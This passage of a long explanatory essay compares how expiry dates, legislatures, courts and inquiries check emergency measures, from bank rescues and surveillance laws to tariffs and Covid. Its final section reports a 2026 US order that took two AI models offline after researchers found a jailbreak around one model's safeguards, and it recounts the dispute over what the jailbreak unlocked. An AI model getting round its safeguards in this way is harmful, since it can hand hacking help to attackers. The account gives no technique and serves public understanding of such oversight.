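The Federal Supreme Court has sided with the government in two related cases. In the first, a shareholder who had invested 149,900 francs in Credit Suisse received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares and sued for most of his money. The court dismissed his claim on 7 October 2025, according to the Bundesgericht's *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025). Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports that the court, in its written reasons, accepted that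 the conditions for using emergency law existed. In October 2026 the court also ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut bonuses for Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). A lower court had held that the ministry could only suspend them.

Neither judgment settles the bond case, because the write-off could have been illegal even if the emergency was real, and the bonus ruling depended on how to read a different law. As a preventive step, the Swiss government plans to give ministries a checklist for testing whether their ordinances are constitutional (Lütolf 2024). A checklist might have caught the problem with Article 5a, but only if someone had had time to use it that Sunday.

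### The rescues compared

| Test | AIG, 2008 | The $700 billion programme | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Credit Suisse, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The Fed, with the Treasury's support | Congress set the sum; the Treasury chose how to use it | The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury secretary together | The Federal Council, with a few legislators' approval |
| On what evidence? | Figures that officials had examined for a few days at most | A forecast of collapse and a plan that soon changed | Withdrawals already under way and a forecast of panic | Months of analysis that ministers saw very late |
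| Who could object? | AIG's board, for a few hours | Legislators and the public, for 13 days | Members of the boards | The finance delegation, for a day; shareholders lost their vote |
| When did it end? | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012 | New commitments ended in October 2010 | When other banks took over the deposits | The guarantees ended in August 2023; the write-off had no end date |
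| Who answered for it? | The Fed, in a case that courts never settled | The Treasury, to overseers who could not stop it | The Fed and the FDIC, in reviews within weeks | The government and FINMA, to an inquiry and courts that are still deciding |

The $700 billion programme left the most room for objections, because legislators voted before the Treasury spent anything. The Silicon Valley Bank rescue had the clearest rule about who decides. The Swiss inquiry produced the fullest explanation of a rescue, but it reported 21 months after the event and could not impose penalties.

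### Did the rescues protect the economy or the powerful?

Defenders of the rescues say letting the companies fail would have hurt ordinary people far more. The best evidence for this is Lehman's bankruptcy, because officials did not rescue the bank and lending seized up around the world within days. The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated in 2010 that the American economy would have been about 11.5% smaller that year without the government's whole response, and they attributed more of the difference to the financial measures than to the stimulus. Their figure comes from a model, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the response. The Swiss inquiry credits the takeover of Credit Suisse with averting a possible international crisis, but a restructuring of the bank was ready to sign and might have averted one too.

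The charge of favouritism is mostly about the terms of the rescues, so it can be true even if the rescues prevented a collapse. AIG's trading partners received full value, while the help for homeowners fell far short of its target. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that politically connected banks were more likely to receive money from the American programme than similar banks without connections, and that the investments in connected banks performed worse. But AIG's shareholders lost most of their company, Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders lost everything, and many of the Credit Suisse bondholders who lost money were professional investors.

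The American public was not grateful for the rescue. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans with a lot of confidence in banks fell from 41% in June 2007 to 32% in June 2008 and 22% a year later. About half of that fall came before the rescue, so the crisis itself must explain much of it. More direct evidence comes from a Pew Research Center survey in July 2010, in which about three-quarters of Americans said the government's economic policies had helped large banks, while most said those policies had done little or nothing for the middle class.

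Many people also didn't know whom to blame. In another Pew survey that month, only 34% knew that the rescue programme had become law under President Bush, and 47% thought it was under President Obama.

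## Do expiry dates, courts, legislatures and inquiries check emergency decisions afterwards?

When a government acts in an emergency, others can usually check its decision later. An expiry date can force a new vote, a legislature can end the measure, a court can strike it down, and an inquiry can find out what went wrong. All four checks have worked at times, but often too late to help the people who needed them most.

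### What happened to the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers?

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Most of it was permanent, but Congress set 16 sections on surveillance to expire at the end of 2005. In 2004 Congress added another temporary power, the "lone wolf" provision, which let investigators monitor a suspected foreign terrorist without showing a link to a foreign group or government.

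In March 2006 Congress made 14 of these 17 powers permanent. The other three were the lone wolf provision; roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect who changes phones; and section 215, which let the government seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight laws that postponed the expiry of these three powers between 2005 and 2019, one of them by only five weeks. All three expired on 15 March 2020.

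For years Congress renewed section 215 without the public knowing how the government was using it. A secret court had allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including who called whom and when. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board then reported that it could not find a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 and two other surveillance powers lapsed on 1 June 2015 because Congress could not agree on a renewal. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection and extended the three powers until December 2019.

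The reform needed both the leak and the expiry date. Congress had renewed section 215 repeatedly before the leak, and without it would probably have done so again. Without the expiry date, the programme's supporters could have kept it by blocking every bill. In 2015 blocking every bill meant losing all three powers, so they had a reason to compromise.

The expiry in 2020 was more of an accident. The House of Representatives passed a renewal in the final week, but the two chambers never agreed on a text, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Liu explains that investigators could still use the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. In April 2024 the Congressional Research Service (2024), which advises Congress, still listed the powers as expired.

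### A war power with no expiry date

Congress authorised military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The authorisation had no expiry date and let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against anyone he determined had planned or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those who did.

Presidents gradually extended the 2001 authorisation for military force from al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 11 attacks, to groups associated with it. By 2021 they had cited the authorisation for operations in 22 countries, according to Brown University's Costs of War project. President Obama relied on it to fight Islamic State, a group that al-Qaeda had publicly disowned. In February 2015 he asked Congress for a separate authorisation for that war, to expire after three years. Neither chamber voted on his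 request. The war continued, so legislators could avoid a difficult vote without halting the campaign. In December 2025 Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq, but not the 2001 one.

The same Congress passed both laws within seven weeks, but only the one with expiry dates forced later legislators to decide whether to renew expiring powers. This is not a controlled comparison, because military operations differ from surveillance in many ways.

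### How Congress lost its simple way to end an emergency

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one that President Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. As the journalist Becky Little describes, Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and required presidents to renew any new emergency every year. It also let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each chamber, without the president's signature.

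That last safeguard ended because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed an American student visa. An immigration judge let him stay, but the House voted to deport him under a law that allowed either chamber to overrule such decisions. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto. The same reasoning applied to emergencies, so in 1985 Congress changed the 1976 act to require a resolution that the president can veto to end an emergency.

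Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives. This reverses Ackerman's rising majorities, because the opponents of an emergency need a large majority to end it.

In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, President Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back. A resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but Biden signed it and had already planned to end the emergency the following month.

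The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of US national emergencies still in force at 48. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since. About half of the 65 emergencies that presidents declared between 1979 and May 2020 were still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's list. One emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late.

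Many of these emergencies support sanctions that most legislators probably favour, so a long emergency is not always an abuse. But yearly renewal is a weak check when the person who holds the power is also the one who renews it. The act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty.

US presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis of Brennan Center data in The Spokesman-Review. The newspaper reported in 2025 that Trump was far exceeding that rate. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) calls on Congress and the courts to restrain him. Congress could do that more easily if it first changed the law so that an emergency ended unless both chambers approved it.

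### Sixteen states limit their governors

All 50 American governors used emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, and legislators responded with more than 750 bills on the subject in 2020 and 2021. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab counts 16 states, with about 43% of the country's population, in which governors permanently lost some of their powers. Legislatures removed the powers in 15 of them, and in the other, Michigan, the state supreme court struck down a 1945 emergency law by four votes to three.

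Many of the new laws set a time limit that only the legislature can extend:

| State | Limit on the governor |
|---|---|
| Montana | An emergency ends after 21 days unless both chambers extend it |
| Pennsylvania | An emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it |
| Kentucky | An emergency ends after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end it sooner |
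| Arkansas | A public health emergency ends after 60 days, but an extension takes effect unless a legislative council vetoes it |
| Kansas | A legislative council can review and revoke the governor's orders |
| Texas | The governor can no longer restrict businesses in an emergency |

Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end the governor's Covid-19 emergency without letting him veto the decision. The state's supreme court blocked this, for much the same reason as in *Chadha*. Legislators then proposed amending the state constitution to permit this, and voters approved the amendment in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%. The legislature used its new power to end the emergency.

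Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks these limits went too far. Many state legislatures meet part-time, and their members have other jobs. He imagines a wildfire in Montana that is only 40% contained on day 21, when too few legislators can get to the capital to vote. He also argues that some of the legislatures represent a minority of voters because of how they drew their districts, whereas the whole state elects the governor. He would keep the governor's powers but call the legislature into session automatically, require more reporting, and let legislators change individual orders.

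The wildfire is hypothetical, and Schwab acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the new limits make disaster responses worse. Still, a 21-day limit could do real damage if the legislature can't meet. The obvious solution is to combine the limit with the automatic session Schwab proposes, and to let members vote remotely. Arkansas lets an extension go ahead if nobody objects, which avoids the problem but again allows legislators to escape responsibility by doing nothing.

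### Why courts defer early and step in late

A judge who hears a case early in an emergency usually has to rely on the government for the facts, and may share the blame if blocking a measure leads to deaths. Cases also take time, because somebody has to suffer a harm, sue and go through appeals. By the time a case reaches the highest court, the danger has often passed and more facts have come out.

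In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the army to remove people from military areas. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens, out of their homes and into camps. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, refused to leave and was convicted. In *Korematsu v. United States* (December 1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three, accepting the army's claim of military necessity. On the same day, it ruled in another case that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The government had announced the day before that it would let people return to the West Coast.

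The government's lawyers did not tell the Supreme Court that naval intelligence had concluded that only a small minority of Japanese Americans posed any risk, or that other agencies had rejected the army's claim that people were signalling to enemy ships. After a historian found documents showing this, a federal judge overturned Korematsu's conviction in 1983. Five years later Congress apologised and awarded $20,000 to each surviving detainee, but many had already died.

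Courts can act much faster. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. The judges had to decide whether any law gave Truman that power, which they could do without assessing secret military reports.

### The tariff ruling

The tariff case of 2026 also depended on what a law allowed. A 1977 statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports, among other economic measures. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and announced tariffs on almost every country. Within about a week, he raised one of the rates on Chinese goods from 34% to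 84% and then to 125%.

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that the power to regulate does not normally include the power to tax, and that Congress says so clearly when it lets a president set tariffs. The dissenters thought that tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports.

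The court did not decide whether the emergencies were real, and the government had argued that no court could. Chief Justice John Roberts, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, pointed out that if courts could not review emergencies, Congress would need a veto-proof majority to stop the president. He also repeated a warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The ruling removed one power from the statute but did not make it harder for presidents to declare emergencies.

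The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals. Importers therefore kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after the first announcement. The pause protected the government from losing revenue if it won the appeals, but it made the eventual refunds much larger. *IEEPA Refund Process Has Begun*, a bulletin from the law firm Kilpatrick, reports that more than 330,000 importers had paid about $166 billion on 53 million shipments. It also reports that a court had struck down new temporary tariffs of 10%.

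By August the government had repaid more than $115 billion in tariffs (Rogelberg, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, 2026). The rest is harder to recover. The government wants to repay only importers who sued, and it told an appeals court that the trade judge had overstepped by ordering refunds for everyone (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). Some importers made mistakes in their claims or could not afford a lawyer. Importers with shipments whose customs accounts are already final may get nothing unless they sue, according to the law firm Troutman.

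In October the trade court allowed a class action on behalf of importers, and in November their lawyers asked for automatic refunds with interest. The government has until 9 December to respond. Shoppers who paid higher prices depend on companies to pass some of the money on.

Even so, these importers have done far better than the people in the camps. The government knows how much each of them paid and can refund it. Returning a tax is also easier than reversing a bank takeover, as the Credit Suisse bondholders have found since a court ruled in their favour.

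### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. It was more than 300 pages long. The Commons completed every stage of the bill in one day and passed it without a formal vote.

Most of the act's temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and every six months the Commons had to vote on whether to keep them. Members renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021. Each time, they had to keep or reject all the remaining temporary powers together. A member who wanted to end the police's power to detain people who might be infectious would also have had to vote against better sick pay and video court hearings.

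The Crown Prosecution Service had already found a problem with that police power in May 2020, when it reviewed the first 44 charges under the act and concluded that all were wrong. The Commons renewed the power four months later along with everything else.

The Coronavirus Act's expiry date also did not apply to the most important measure, the lockdown. Ministers imposed the lockdown in England mainly under a public health act from 1984, so rejecting the Coronavirus Act would not have ended the restrictions on leaving home. The 1984 act let ministers make urgent rules first and seek parliament's approval afterwards. The first full set of rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

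The renewal vote in September 2020 gave members some leverage. Dozens of the government's own supporters threatened to rebel, and the health secretary promised that, where possible, the Commons would vote on major national restrictions before they took effect. The Commons voted on the November lockdown the day before it began.

### Did Britain lock down a week too late?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It found that ministers might have avoided a full lockdown if they had brought in milder measures sooner.

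The inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, nearly half of all deaths in the first wave. When infections double every three or four days, a week's delay can multiply them about fourfold, so a large number is plausible.

Critics dispute how much of the fall in infections was due to the lockdown. The statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections had probably begun to fall before 23 March, as people changed their behaviour. If so, a model that attributes most of the fall to the lockdown would overestimate the effect of an earlier lockdown. The estimate also covers only the first wave. Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might have died in a later wave, though others would have lived long enough to receive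 a vaccine.

These criticisms weaken the figure of 23,000 more than the finding that the government was late. On 16 March ministers advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and if that advice helped to bring infections down, giving it sooner would have saved lives too. The inquiry had not yet finished examining the harm from lockdowns, so its estimate cannot show whether an earlier lockdown would have been better overall.

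The inquiry was good at obtaining evidence. The Cabinet Office went to court to avoid handing over unedited messages and notebooks from the former prime minister Boris Johnson, and lost. But the report came out more than five and a half years after the lockdown began, by which time Johnson had left office and parliament. British law also bars such inquiries from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. In Bovens's terms, ministers had to explain themselves, but the only consequence left was damage to their reputations.

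Inquiries can be faster than that. In June 2020, Sweden appointed a commission to examine its response to the pandemic. In its first report that December, while the second wave was still going on, the commission criticised the failure to protect old people in care.

### When does each safeguard work?

| Measure | Who had to act? | Did the public know the important facts? | Was a remedy still possible? |
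|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | Congress, to keep it | Not until 2013 | Congress could stop future collection |
| The 2001 war authorisation | Congress, to end it | Only in part | Congress could stop future operations |
| National emergencies | Two-thirds of Congress, to end one against the president's wishes | Usually | Often |
| The wartime camps | Detainees, by suing | No, because the government hid evidence | Only an apology and some money |
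| The 2025 tariffs | Importers, by suing | Yes | Mostly, through refunds |
| Britain's late lockdown | Ministers, to start it | Only in part | No, for those who had died |

Expiry dates work best when somebody other than the user of the power has to vote to keep it. They also work better when legislators can vote on each power separately and know how the government has used it. Section 215 shows that a vote achieves little without that knowledge. The Coronavirus Act shows that a government can also use a second law with weaker limits, so legislators need to put an expiry date on every law the government is using.

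Legislatures are a strong check on emergency measures that expire without their approval, but a weak one on measures that continue until they act to end them. They also have to be able to meet in time, which is a bigger problem in Montana than in Washington.

Courts check emergency decisions best when the dispute is about what a law allows, as with the steel mills and the tariffs, and worst when the answer depends on secret facts about a danger. If a case is likely to take a year, the court can limit the damage by hearing it faster or by making the government keep the records it would need to repay people.

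An inquiry can uncover facts that courts and legislators lacked, but it usually reports after they have finished their reviews and the measure has expired. A government could set up the inquiry at the start of an emergency and require a short first report before the first vote on renewing the measure. Legislators would then have some independent evidence while they could still end the measure.

These safeguards can do little about a decision not to act. If ministers do not order a lockdown, there is no order to expire or for a court to strike down. Legislators can demand action if they know about the danger, but in February 2020 they relied largely on ministers to tell them how serious it was.

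## What happened when the United States stopped two AI models within a day?

In June 2026, American officials heard that people could get around the safeguards on a new AI model from Anthropic. About a day later, a government order had taken that model and a second Anthropic model offline. The government lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

### One model in two versions

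Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models this good at hacking were too dangerous for the general public, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards.

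Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second quarrel. Officials had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to use an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic later told the government it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked. The firm named in press reports said there was no basis for linking it with China.

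The administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was also pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, so officials had controls in mind before anyone warned them about the model.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Amazon reported to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The warning was more credible because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had a financial reason to keep quiet.

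The times below are in US Eastern Time and come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak. That evening and the next morning, at least five other companies also call senior officials |
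| Early on Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one of them |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| Friday 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
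| Tuesday 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let any "foreign person" use either model. The term covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

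Lutnick seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. According to a US official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Hours of requests or a 90-minute ultimatum?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests, and that Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

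Sources close to Anthropic say that the company had no earlier warning of a national security threat, got no details on the 1 p.m. call, and never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was available. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official said the company had told the administration that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

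The accounts are partly compatible. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so officials could have issued an ultimatum and then spent the afternoon arguing. But talks early on Friday would contradict Anthropic's account, and people could check who was right if a log of the calls were published. The alleged refusal may be partly a matter of interpretation, since a company that insists a flaw is trivial can sound as if it is refusing to fix it.

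Anthropic also says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. An official complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. But Anthropic had said publicly at launch that perfect protection against jailbreaks was probably impossible.

### A grave flaw or a minor one?

Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws.

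Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find all of them. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

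The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. A determined attacker might have got more from the same jailbreak, and an official told Fox Business that it unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replies that it had deliberately set its safeguards to block many harmless requests along with dangerous ones, and that the jailbreak unlocked only harmless ones. This is the central factual dispute, and the public evidence does not settle it.

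It is also unclear how many independent warnings the government had. The official who spoke to Fox Business said that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround while testing Fable 5. If the other five had heard about it from Amazon, officials had little more than one report.

There may have been another reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a source who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak, so the company had no chance to answer it.

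Many security experts opposed the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter that had over 40 signatures by Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that defenders would lose more than attackers. The signatures are good evidence of what the profession thought, but they don't show that each signatory tested the model.

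*Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Krikorian, the technology chief of Firefox maker Mozilla, cites a rare outside comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated attack ten times with each of two models. GPT-5.5 completed it twice and an earlier version of Mythos three times. That difference could easily be chance, and Mythos 5 was newer than the version tested, so the result is weak evidence of how far ahead Mythos 5 was.

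### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send these letters under the Export Administration Regulations, its rules on what American companies may send abroad. The licence requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule would normally need.

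The bureau has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* in Just Security. The Anthropic letter was much broader, covering every foreigner in the world. It also applied "until further notice", according to the text quoted by News Times (2026).

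*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers that the letter cited. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other applies when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing this, but it knows of no precedent for using the power against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

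Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law on emerging technologies requires. They listed twelve questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), and requested answers by 26 June. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler was describing the normal procedure for "is informed" letters, but the law on emerging technologies may have required more.

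### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Someone in Paris can get an answer from Fable 5 without the model crossing a border. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as exporting access to a capability without exporting the technology. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, export law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Much of the order therefore depended on whether letting people use a model counts as releasing it.

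The government has two plausible arguments. The first, predicted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might then amount to handing over the technology. For the second, the law professor Rozenshtein suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone use hacking equipment covered by the rules. Users clearly receive the answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not specify which answers were the problem.

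The bureau's past opinions are evidence against the government. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that using software remotely was not an export, and companies have relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review also draws an analogy with older software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a version called object code, which people can hardly read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer from Fable 5 a controlled release.

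Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The critics have the better case about people who only send the model questions, but the government's case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

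### A lawsuit without a ruling

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

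Judges could have ruled on the meaning of "export", as they did on "regulate" in the tariff case. But even the quick ruling on the steel mills took about three times as long as this order lasted. The government could send another such letter at any time, and the courts would have to start over.

The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic lasted long enough for a court to rule on it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck it down and found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling gives more reason to suspect that the June order was also a punishment, but doesn't prove it. Officials deny any connection, and Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had earlier helped repair relations with Anthropic.

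### Settled without a published standard

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks reached an impasse. According to a US official, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said Anthropic's changes were not good enough.

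Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It says the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is unclear why the models had to stay offline for more than two weeks. The test results might explain this, but Krikorian writes that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing while the order was being carried out.

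Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose who used it. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use it but kept the controls on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

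The letter of 26 June said that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not define "appropriate". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It acknowledged that governments still had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting a severity scale with other companies. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration first. A developer can't easily follow that rule, because nobody has said how to measure Mythos' level.

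### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer. On 26 June it offered the model to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

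CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch, and the company scheduled the public launch for 9 July. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", because an executive order of 2 June had made this kind of testing voluntary.

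OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A request backed by that threat is hard to distinguish from an order, except that an order is easier to challenge in court. And because officials say they never gave permission, the public cannot easily hold them to account for giving it.

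The government handled GPT-5.6 better in one respect. Nobody outside the testing depended on the model yet, so the delay disrupted its future users less than a sudden withdrawal would have. The government also had weeks to examine GPT-5.6 before the launch, whereas it acted on Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's call.

### Was the order justified?

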